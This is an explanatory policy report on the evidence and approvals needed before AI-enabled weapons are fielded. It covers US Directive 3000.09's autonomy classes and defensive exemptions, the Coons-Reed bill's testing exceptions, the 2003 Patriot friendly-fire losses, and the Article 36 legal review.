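# AI in offensive and defensive weapons: the staged evidence needed before fielding

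## What AI does in a weapon, and who decides to fire

An AI-enabled weapon system uses a learned model, which is software trained on examples, to help detect, identify, select or engage targets. Armed forces want such models for defence against drones and missiles that arrive faster, or in greater numbers, than a crew can handle. They also want them for attack, often in places where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a news account of a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of these projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in operational use.

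How a weapon recognises things is separate from its autonomy, which is how much it may do without a person. Some naval guns from the 1980s can fire by themselves but contain no learned model, while a new missile with a trained image recogniser may hit only what a pilot has selected. The easiest way to distinguish AI from autonomy is to follow a single engagement (one use of force against one object) from start to finish.

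### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with *detection*, which means finding possible objects in radar, camera and microphone data that is mostly background. A trained model can help by separating a small drone from the trees and rooftops behind it. *Tracking* then links successive detections of the same object to estimate its position, speed and future path. Standard estimation formulas do this well while the object stays in view. A trained model is more useful when a vehicle passes behind a building and the system must determine whether the vehicle that emerges is the same one.

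*Identification* assigns the object to a class, such as drone or bird, tank or tractor, enemy or friendly. The model takes an image and returns a label with a score, and engineers set the threshold above which the system treats the label as true. This kind of automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

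*Selection* is the choice of which identified objects to engage. A crew might identify forty vehicles as tanks and select three of them. Software can rank the candidates for the crew or make the choice itself. The *decision to fire* then commits the weapon at a particular moment, after a check of the rules of engagement and of what is near the target. Even when a tank has been correctly identified and properly selected, it may be right to hold fire while an ambulance drives past it. Software can time the shot, or make the whole decision if its designers and commanders allow that.

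*Firing* includes guiding the munition to its target, which a trained model can also do. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons, gave an example in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Some Ukrainian drones can now continue to the target and hit it when jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre. If the pilot had already marked a vehicle, the model in such a drone only guides it there, but if the model picks from a stored library of permitted targets after the link drops, it also selects the target.

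The last step is *assessment*, which determines what the shot did and whether another should follow. A model can compare images from before and after the shot. An error here may waste a second round on a wreck or let a live threat through.

The steps can be split among several machines and people. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Needing so many people to operate one small drone explains much of the pressure to automate.

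### Fixed rules and trained models

A history from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces autonomous functions in US weapons back eight decades. Its examples include two-stage munitions. A person chooses a group of targets, a carrier releases smaller guided munitions over the group, and each of these selects its own target within it.

The usual example of a weapon that fires by itself is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships. Horowitz explained that when more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. By his count, roughly 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with older software like the Phalanx's, which follows rules written by engineers. A rule might concern an object's speed, or whether its course will meet the ship.

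Missiles that home on enemy radars work in a similarly simple way. A pilot who believes a hostile radar is operating in an area launches the missile. After a set distance, its seeker switches on, finds a radar and steers into it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch. Horowitz pointed out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. The missile would then have identified its target correctly, but the strike could still be a disaster because the decision to fire was wrong.

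A trained recognition model changes how the weapon identifies targets. Horowitz described a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area, carrying an image classifier trained to recognise Russian tanks. It flies out, turns on its seeker and checks images until one matches. As with the radar-seeking missile, no one steps in after launch. An engineer can read a speed threshold and work out which objects will cross it, but nobody can do this with a classifier because its criterion is spread across a very large number of trained parameters. To find out how it handles a burnt-out tank or a tractor under camouflage netting, someone has to test it on examples of each.

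Horowitz calls both the Phalanx software and the trained classifier deterministic. This is fair in the sense that a classifier with fixed parameters will give the same answer to the same image. But this is less reassuring than it seems, because the same image hardly ever occurs twice on a battlefield.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are a different kind of AI. Horowitz thinks their limits probably make them unfit to run autonomous weapons.

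### Three classes, by what the operator does

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The clearest public set of terms comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the software is.

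A *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition on its final approach.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator.

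An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop it before unacceptable damage occurs.

People often describe these as a human "in the loop", "out of the loop" and "on the loop". Under the directive, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon because it can fire without anyone's approval, though the shorthand makes it look like a midpoint between the other two. Its definition also requires that a person have time to understand what is happening and react before the harm is complete, so a stop button alone is not real supervision.

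In the directive, a "specific target group" is a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a munition against a particular column of tanks on a road has therefore selected a target in the directive's sense. If the operator instead sends it to look for tanks, the munition selects the target.

How a crew uses a weapon can also affect its classification. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous when the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that its seeker, when it switches on, will find only the selected targets. By the directive's logic, the same missile is being used as an autonomous weapon if the crew launches it into an area where nobody has selected a target.

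Switching modes can also change a weapon's class. A ship's gun may wait for an operator to choose each target in one mode and run by itself in another. When the Department of Defense decides which weapons need review by senior officials, it treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous. A weapon counts as purely semi-autonomous only if no mode is intended to work autonomously. For anyone gathering evidence, "autonomous mode" is a more exact term than "autonomous weapon", because good results in one mode may be little evidence of how the weapon performs in the other.

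The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. What follows concerns only physical weapons. The definitions may change, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026.

### Why people still disagree over the terms

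The Congressional Research Service says lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development, while Horowitz says some 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons for four decades. They must be referring to different weapons, although the Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as using sensors and algorithms to find and destroy a target without manual control, which seems to cover a Phalanx in its automatic mode.

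Radar-seeking missiles are similarly hard to classify. Horowitz calls them semi-autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, notes that the broad definition in common use counts them as autonomous weapons, along with close-in ship guns and many loitering munitions. The classification depends on whether a pilot who launches a missile in the belief that a radar is there has selected the radar that the missile eventually hits.

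Gubrud (2015) had already raised this problem with the directive's original 2012 text. He wrote that a semi-autonomous weapon could have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection, and that it could still be sent on a hunting mission because an operator could do the selecting before the search began. The distinction therefore depended on what selection meant, and the 2012 text defined it only as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 text instead defines it as the identification of a target for engagement. This is arguably worse, because a semi-autonomous weapon's software is also allowed to identify potential targets. The examples of what counts as a specific target group address Gubrud's point better than the definition of selection does.

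Governments and campaigners also disagree about how much human involvement is enough. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised US directive's definitions, and noted that dozens of countries have shown interest in a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons operating without "meaningful human control". A commander who understands a munition well and sends it into a carefully chosen area could satisfy the American standard, but the two camps dispute whether that commander has meaningful control over the strike that follows. A ban based on a broad definition of autonomous weapons could also cover ship defences that most navies have relied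 on for years.

Misreadings of the policy have added to the difficulty. Horowitz recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups took the 2012 directive as a sign that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed that it banned autonomous weapons. The directive did not ban them, and US policy still does not.

In the newest argument, Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover ground-based software that fuses sensor feeds, chooses targets and assigns drones to them. If such software picks the target and a drone only flies to the coordinates, an examiner who looks only at the drone will miss the target selection. They have a good point, and it follows from the directive's own test, which depends on what the operator does, not what the weapon is made of. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so someone must first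 decide whether targeting software is one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update.

Even careful writers use "autonomous" inconsistently. Bondar and Mande state that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but in the next sentence they call Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous. Official statements also need close reading. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The Phalanx can do both, so the official's statement is consistent with it only if the fixed rules it follows do not count as AI.

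### Two invented weapons

Two imaginary systems will serve as running examples. They are simple, but they contain most of the difficulties.

The first is a counter-drone gun that defends an air base. A radar and a camera find and track whatever flies near the perimeter, and a trained model labels each track as a hostile drone or as something else. The other tracks include birds, the base's own drones and aircraft on approach with people in them. These are all non-targets, meaning objects or people that the weapon must not engage, including civilians, friendly forces and decoys. In one mode, the operator selects each target before the gun fires. In the other, the gun selects targets and fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop it.

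The second is a loitering munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles. It carries a camera and a trained classifier, and it destroys itself when it strikes. While its data link holds, it can send pictures of candidate vehicles to an operator, who selects one or rejects them all. It can also work without the link, using the classifier to score the vehicles it sees and attacking the first that scores above the threshold. In this mode it is autonomous under the directive, however carefully a commander drew the search area, because "armoured vehicles" is a general class.

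| Weapon and mode | Who or what selects the target | What the operator can do next | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, operator selects | Operator | Hold or stop fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Gun, automatic | Gun | Watch, and stop fire | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Munition, link in use | Operator, from its pictures | Call off the strike while the link lasts | Semi-autonomous |
| Munition, no link | Munition | Nothing | Autonomous |

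In the semi-autonomous modes, a person decides whether to fire after the model labels a target, and may catch a mistake. In the automatic mode, that person has to notice the mistake and act before the rounds arrive. Once the munition is operating without its link, nobody can catch a mistake, so any confidence the commander has in it must come from evidence gathered before launch. What would someone have to show before the gun may fire by itself over a working airfield, and before the munition may choose a vehicle that no person has looked at?

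## Why defensive and offensive uses need different evidence

The gun and the munition could run almost the same recognition software, yet test results good enough to let the gun fire by itself might fall far short of what the munition needs before it can choose a vehicle without its link. The evidence needed depends on where and when each weapon works, what surrounds the target, and who suffers when the weapon fires wrongly or fails to fire. These conditions tend to favour defensive weapons, though less reliably than the word "defensive" suggests, and US policy relies on them when it exempts some defensive weapons from a senior review.

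### What changes the burden of proof

If a small drone flies at 30 metres a second and the gun's radar first detects it 1,500 metres out, it will arrive in 50 seconds. Confirming the track and pointing the camera take some of that time, and the gun has to hit the drone well short of the fence. One operator might manage a single drone in the time left, but probably not ten arriving together. The munition has more time because it can circle, and a parked tank will probably still be there in five minutes. A person could therefore look at the picture if the link were working, and the argument for the autonomous mode is that jamming may cut the link. So the two programmes need to show different things before anyone asks about accuracy. The base should run the same simulated raids in both modes and show that its operators miss drones that the automatic mode stops. The munition's sponsor should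 show that jamming cuts the link often enough to matter, and that a relay aircraft or a second pass would not solve the problem.

The gun encounters fairly few kinds of non-target, and a recorder left running at the base for some months would capture most of them. A munition searching a battlefield from above encounters tractors, lorries, ambulances, burnt-out hulks, decoys and its own side's tanks, any of them half hidden by trees or netting, and nobody can write out the full list. However, the gun could have an excellent overall false-engagement rate and still be unsafe around an approaching transport aircraft with fifty people aboard, because that aircraft is one track among thousands of birds.

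The gun is meant to destroy an uncrewed machine, although falling rounds and wreckage can still hurt people. The munition usually kills a crew when it works as intended. Correctly classifying a vehicle as a tank does not show whether its crew are surrendering or whether it is carrying wounded, and better images of tanks will not change that. The commander has to rule out such cases beforehand by choosing where and when to use the munition, and the programme has to show that commanders can do this with the information they will actually have.

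The gun also stays in one place. Engineers can survey its arcs of fire, block the sectors that face the control tower or the nearest village, and collect data there in every season. The evidence is strong because much of it is specific to that base, but for the same reason, much of it will no longer apply if the gun moves to another base. The munition will fly over ground that its testers may never have seen. Good results in a desert are weak evidence of how it will perform in a snowy birch forest, so testers need evidence from a range of places that shows where performance starts to fail.

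Holding fire usually does more harm to the base than to the munition's commander. If the gun wrongly ignores a drone, the drone may hit a barracks, whereas a commander whose munition wrongly ignores a tank has generally lost an opportunity and perhaps the munition. The Department of Defense allows for this in its directive, which defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and explicitly not as "never engaging targets". But the harm depends on the situation. The base has little reason to hurry when a hobbyist's camera drone is over the fence, while the munition's commander has good reason to hurry when an armoured column is about to overrun a trench. If a programme tolerates more false engagements because holding fire is dangerous, it should do so only when that danger exists.

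An operator can stop the gun between bursts but cannot recall rounds already fired, so the main opportunity to abort is between the target appearing on the display and the gun firing. Testers can time that interval and check whether operators use it. When the munition has no link, nobody can abort its attack. Its only safeguards are those its designers built in, such as a boundary it will not cross, a time limit, and a rule that ends the attack if the score drops during descent. Each safeguard has to work on its own and needs its own tests.

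Finally, both weapons face an enemy who adapts. Attackers can change a drone's shape, fly it low and slowly like a bird, or send cheap decoys to empty the gun's magazine. They might also fly it in behind an aircraft on approach. But they must bring the drone to the base, where the defenders record every attempt and can retrain the model on it. Tank crews can add netting, timber or cages whenever they like, and can park beside a clinic. The munition destroys itself when it strikes, and if it has no data link, its images are lost. Its owner may not find out that the enemy has adapted until many strikes have gone wrong. Test results for the munition therefore probably go out of date sooner than those for the gun, and with less warning.

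The gun has the easier case on most of these points because of the conditions it operates in, not because it is defensive. If the same gun were mounted on a lorry in a crowded city, it would no longer have surveyed arcs or a familiar sky. The munition would face much less clutter in a stretch of open desert that scouts had watched for a week. An evaluator should ask which conditions hold in the proposed use and demand evidence to cover those that do not.

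### The American exemption, condition by condition

US policy includes several of these conditions in a rule. An autonomous weapon ordinarily needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Paragraph 1.2.d of Directive 3000.09 exempts four categories from that requirement: semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment (which seem to include jammers), and two categories of defensive weapons that can destroy things.

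The older exemption covers the defence of places and vehicles with people in them. Its first condition is *operator supervision*. The gun meets this condition only if its operator has enough time to intervene, which the base has to establish by trial. The munition without its link fails the condition whatever its mission, so sending it to protect a friendly unit would not make it exempt.

The weapon must also select and engage only *materiel targets*, meaning equipment. This condition is less strict than it sounds, because equipment can have people inside. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, noted in its coverage of the 2023 revision that enemy tanks usually do. A crewed aircraft is arguably equipment in the same sense, so the condition may not stop an automatic gun from treating one as a permitted kind of target.

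The weapon must be used for *local defence*, and its purpose must be to intercept an attempted *time-critical or saturation attack*. The directive does not define these terms. A gun on the base's perimeter plainly counts as local defence, but a launcher far forward of the base is a harder case. The natural reading of a time-critical or saturation attack is one that arrives too fast, or with too many weapons at once, for a person to select each target. A single slow drone taking photographs fits neither description well, though the base could still shoot it down in the mode where an operator selects the target.

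Finally, the weapon protects either an installation with personnel, in static defence, or a platform with people on board, such as a ship. The drafters presumably considered the danger of holding fire, since in either case an attack that isn't stopped can kill someone.

The 2023 revision added the other defensive category, for weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment. These weapons must still be supervised and limited to materiel targets, but they no longer have to be for local defence or against time-critical or saturation attacks. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon for its own protection. If it wandered near a tank formation, it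 could fight, and its cannon would not have needed senior approval. The looser conditions seem backwards, because a force loses less when an uncrewed vehicle is destroyed than when a barracks is, so the case for accepting false engagements should be weaker.

Exempt weapons must still be tested. The directive requires a legal review and realistic developmental and operational testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the department buys it. Officials are also supposed to document their finding that a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify the weapon outside the exempt uses without senior approval. An exempt programme avoids a review in which three senior officials, with their own staffs and no stake in the programme, ask whether the tests were good enough. Few programmes may ever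 have faced this review. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

### What the Coons-Reed bill would change

Congress may enact different exceptions. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which copies much of the directive into statute. Its subsection (d) lists ten exceptions. Several repeat exclusions from the directive's scope, such as mines and unguided munitions, and one repeats the directive's category for uncrewed vehicles almost word for word. The exception for intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks is broader than the directive's because it drops the words "local defense" and applies whether the weapon protects an installation, a crewed platform or something else.

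| Condition | Directive: crewed sites and platforms | Directive: uncrewed vehicles | Coons-Reed: intercepting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator supervision | Required | Required | Required |
| Materiel targets only | Required | Required | Required |
| Local defence | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Required | Not required | Required |
| What the weapon may protect | Installations with personnel, crewed platforms | Deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | Anything |
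| Duty to test | Remains | Remains | Appears to lapse under the bill |

The last row follows from two cross-references. Subsection (f) makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for realistic testing of each system "covered by the policy set forth in subsection (a)". Subsection (d) takes the excepted weapons out of both that policy and subsection (b), which separately requires routine testing throughout a system's life. On a plain reading, the gun in its automatic mode would therefore be exempt from both the review and the bill's testing duties, though the drafters may not have intended this. The directive would still require tests, but the Pentagon can rewrite a directive far more easily than a statute, and the president has already ordered it to update this one. The bill's prohibitions would still apply, including one on lethal force by autonomous weapons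 without appropriate human judgment.

However, subsection (c)(4) calls for a fresh review of weapons that the directive's process exempted, which seems to contradict subsection (d) if (d) excepts the same weapons. One way to reconcile them is to confine the fresh review to weapons exempt under the directive but not under the bill. An autonomous jammer might be an example, because the bill has no exception for non-lethal force outside cyberspace.

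The tenth exception matters more for the munition. It covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors, if the Secretary of Defense has reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives. The Secretary must also notify the congressional defense committees, any of which can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. This standard is demanding because it would not be enough for the munition to meet its own specification. But if the munition qualified, the exception would also appear to exempt it from the testing clause, including the duty to test later software changes.

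The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of the bill in its draft of the annual defence authorization act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text "largely tracks" Coons-Reed and also borrows substantially from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The association describes the testing director's duty as applying to "covered systems" and does not discuss the defensive exceptions. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the committee's bill, lists the relevant provision as section 1647, under nearly the same title as the Coons-Reed section. The similarity between the bills does not show that the committee kept every exception, so the gap in testing is a finding about the Coons-Reed bill only. Whether the committee closed the gap depends on the exceptions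 in section 1647 and on which systems the section covers.

The question remained open in the autumn. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the committee's bill (BillTrack50, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to add safeguards to the bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### Patriot in 2003

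Defensive weapons can also kill friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American missile system that protects troops and bases from aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people aboard them. Its software classified radar tracks by how they moved, using rules written by engineers rather than a learned model.

On 23 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, received no reply, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It judged the classification rules too broad because they were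 based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

Other failures left the crew with little information for checking the label on the screen. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup query, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited its picture of the surrounding airspace. The board listed "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and a person still made the decision to fire.

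Ten days later a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that this battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once its launchers were ordered to readiness. Between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, fired at the source and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt.

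The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a report of January 2005. The system had done its main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it covered, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,500 for every missile engaged. With some sixty batteries in operation, there were millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If a system makes one million independent classifications, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, the expected number of errors is one, and the probability of at least one is about 63 per cent. The panel also found that identification equipment had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that the operating procedures were largely automatic. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

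Directive 3000.09 did not exist in 2003, but Scharre names Patriot as the kind of system its exemption covers. A supervised battery defending troops against a fast missile would seem to meet the conditions, yet the errors still happened. One followed a human decision and the other, on Scharre's account, happened in automatic mode, so requiring an operator's approval would not have been enough. The relevant trial for the gun is an aircraft approaching late in a raid with failed identification equipment, while the operator expects drones. Correctly rejecting thousands of birds does not show how the gun would perform in that situation.

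### Where defence shades into attack

A weapon's parts rarely serve only one mission. The US Navy's SM-6 missile intercepts aircraft and missiles, and can also strike ships. The gun's radar could trace a drone's path back to its launch point and pass the coordinates to the munition. The radar might have an excellent record of telling drones from birds, but that is almost no evidence about who is standing at the launch point ten minutes later. It might be the drone's crew, or a farmer looking at what they left behind. Because the directive's exemption depends on how the force intends to use the weapon, an interceptor approved for defending a base would need senior review before it could hunt vehicles autonomously. But an exempt defensive system can still select the targets for an attack, so Bondar and Mande's worry about targeting software on the ground applies to defence too.

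Distance creates a similar difficulty. Since 2023 the exemption has covered networked defence in which the weapon is away from the installation it protects. If the base replaces its gun with an interceptor battery 80 kilometres away, the interceptor may fly over towns and civilian air routes, and it will depend on tracks from other units' sensors. The exemption stays the same even though the defence benefits less from a fixed site and familiar airspace. The evidence needed would include how old the track data is when it reaches the launcher, what happens when two sensors give conflicting data, and where the wreckage lands.

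Breaking Defense drew a more alarming conclusion from the networked wording, reporting that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. The directive does not clearly support this. It permits a gap between the weapon and the installation and does not require the operator to sit beside the weapon, but the exemption still depends on the operator's ability to end an engagement in time. A weapon designed to keep selecting targets after losing contact with its only operator no longer meets that condition. A sensible programme would design the weapon to cease fire or hand control to someone on site when the link fails, then cut the link during trials to check that it does.

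The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section headed "Standards for Networked, Autonomous, Kinetic Capabilities to Protect Against Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems".

### Keeping the exemption or narrowing it

People under attack have the best claim to the exemption from senior review. Drone designs can change faster than a senior review can finish, and a base without an approved automatic gun may face the next raid with tired crews firing rifles, who also hit the wrong targets. Navies have used automatic close-in guns since the 1980s. A senior review would not produce new test data, and testing is required either way. On this view, the exemption's conditions already limit it to cases in which delay would lead to deaths and a person cannot select every target.

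One argument for narrowing the exemption is that the 2003 errors came from systems of the kind it covers, even though those systems followed rules that engineers could read. Long service by rule-based guns is also weak evidence about a learned classifier. The duty to test depends on enforcement, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut the testing director's office by two-thirds. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can already waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so urgency is a weaker objection to narrowing the exemption than it seems.

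The original exemption for crewed bases and ships is worth keeping because its conditions match the circumstances that make the gun easier to justify. The newer category for uncrewed vehicles should have the same limits to local defence and to time-critical or saturation attacks. Networked defences should be required to stop firing if they lose the network, unless supervision can continue without it. The Coons-Reed bill could remove any doubt about its testing clause by adding a sentence that applies subsection (f) to the weapons excepted by subsection (d). Where a learned model decides which aircraft are hostile, an exempt programme should also have to show its results on crewed friendly aircraft to an outside evaluator before the automatic mode is switched on. This would take far less time than a full senior review and would address the error that killed three people in 2003.

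## The approvals required, and the uses ruled out in advance

No defensive exemption covers the munition when it works without its link, so its sponsor needs approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. Each time, the officials must verify a published list of points. Programme staff who read both lists before planning their tests can collect the evidence the officials need. Lawyers ask further questions about every weapon, including the gun. Some governments and campaigners would also forbid certain uses regardless of test results.

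### The two senior reviews

The first review comes before *formal development*, the stage at which a programme commits to building a particular design. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The second comes before *fielding*, which the Department of Defense defines as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The same officials must approve, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group of officials, including representatives of the general counsel and the testing director, supports both reviews. It can also give early advice on whether a weapon needs a review.

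| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can, with the actual displays, training and doctrine |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish engagements within the limits its commander intends, or stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
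| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design addresses failures, tampering and cyberattack | The protections are in place, with a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in those conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
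| Operators | No separate item | Training explains the weapon's limits, and its displays are easy to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review is mostly about designs and plans, so the munition's sponsor could pass it without flying a full trial. The second is mostly about demonstrations, but its list has no separate item for non-targets or for limits of time and area. The directive's general policy still requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within such limits, so the sponsor should bring results on both subjects. Those results might show what the munition did when it reached the edge of its search area without finding a tank, and how often it would have attacked each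 kind of non-target.

Neither list contains a pass mark. Before fielding, the officials verify that tests *assess* performance, to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement. The only test result the list requires is rapid reprogramming. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the drafters expected numbers to exist somewhere, but the directive has none. The sponsor should therefore propose its own numbers at the first review, to avoid arguing about what is good enough at the second, when everyone already knows the results.

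Two of the ethical principles call for test evidence. "Reliable" AI must have well-defined uses and be tested within them. "Governable" AI must allow people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but nobody can do this with the munition once its link is lost. Its sponsor would have to argue that the boundary, the time limit and the rule for breaking off an attack serve the same purpose, and support that argument with trials of each.

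Many programmes may be poorly prepared to make such arguments. In the auditors' survey that KJZZ reported, four of the ten project officials said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But testers work from requirements, so they may never test what the requirements leave out. The division that helps teach programmes about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

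### Changes that need a new review

A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Adding an autonomous mode to a weapon that was not autonomous also requires both reviews, unless an exemption applies.

Suppose the officials approve the munition for use against tanks in open desert. A version that also attacks towed guns, or one built for northern forests, would plainly need a new review. The case is less clear when engineers retrain the classifier on 2,000 pictures of tanks under timber cages. The mission and the target list stay the same, but every parameter in the model may change, and the new model may classify tractors differently. The directive doesn't specify how much an algorithm must change before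 it differs substantially. The sponsor could ask the officials to approve a stated range of changes in advance, along with a fixed set of tests that every retrained model must pass. If the approval is written in general terms instead, the programme will be judging its own changes.

These triggers apply to modified versions. If the enemy starts fitting cages and the munition is unchanged, the text does not clearly require a new review, even though the evidence behind the approval is out of date. Only the separate duty to monitor fielded weapons would cover this case.

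### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy, and the directive extends this to modifications. The gun therefore needs a legal review even if it is exempt from the senior review.

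Reviewers usually ask first whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, then whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. For an artillery shell, they can largely answer these questions from data on accuracy, fragments and duds. The law's other requirements apply mainly to whoever orders the attack. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

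This division of labour does not hold for the munition. The commander can judge the area before launch, but the classifier and its threshold determine which vehicle in that area gets hit. The lawyers therefore need to know how often the munition would attack each kind of non-target, in each kind of terrain and weather where a commander might use it. They also need to know how reliably it stays inside its boundary, what happens to the warhead if it finds nothing, and what commanders will know about the area at launch. An average over all conditions would be of little use, because mistaking one tractor in a thousand for a tank might be tolerable on an empty plain but indefensible during a harvest.

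The review may find the munition lawful only under certain conditions, for example only where recent reconnaissance shows that civilians have left. Trials with real staff should check that commanders can get this reconnaissance in time, because the condition can't protect civilians without it. Because the finding depends on how a particular model performs, retraining the model reopens the review.

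Article 36 has weaknesses as a safeguard. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and no outside body checks the reviews. Relatively few of the protocol's parties appear to carry them out regularly.

Britain has ratified the protocol, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre conduct its reviews. In November 2024 the ministry published a separate policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which governs AI across the whole organisation. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of defence and requires project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

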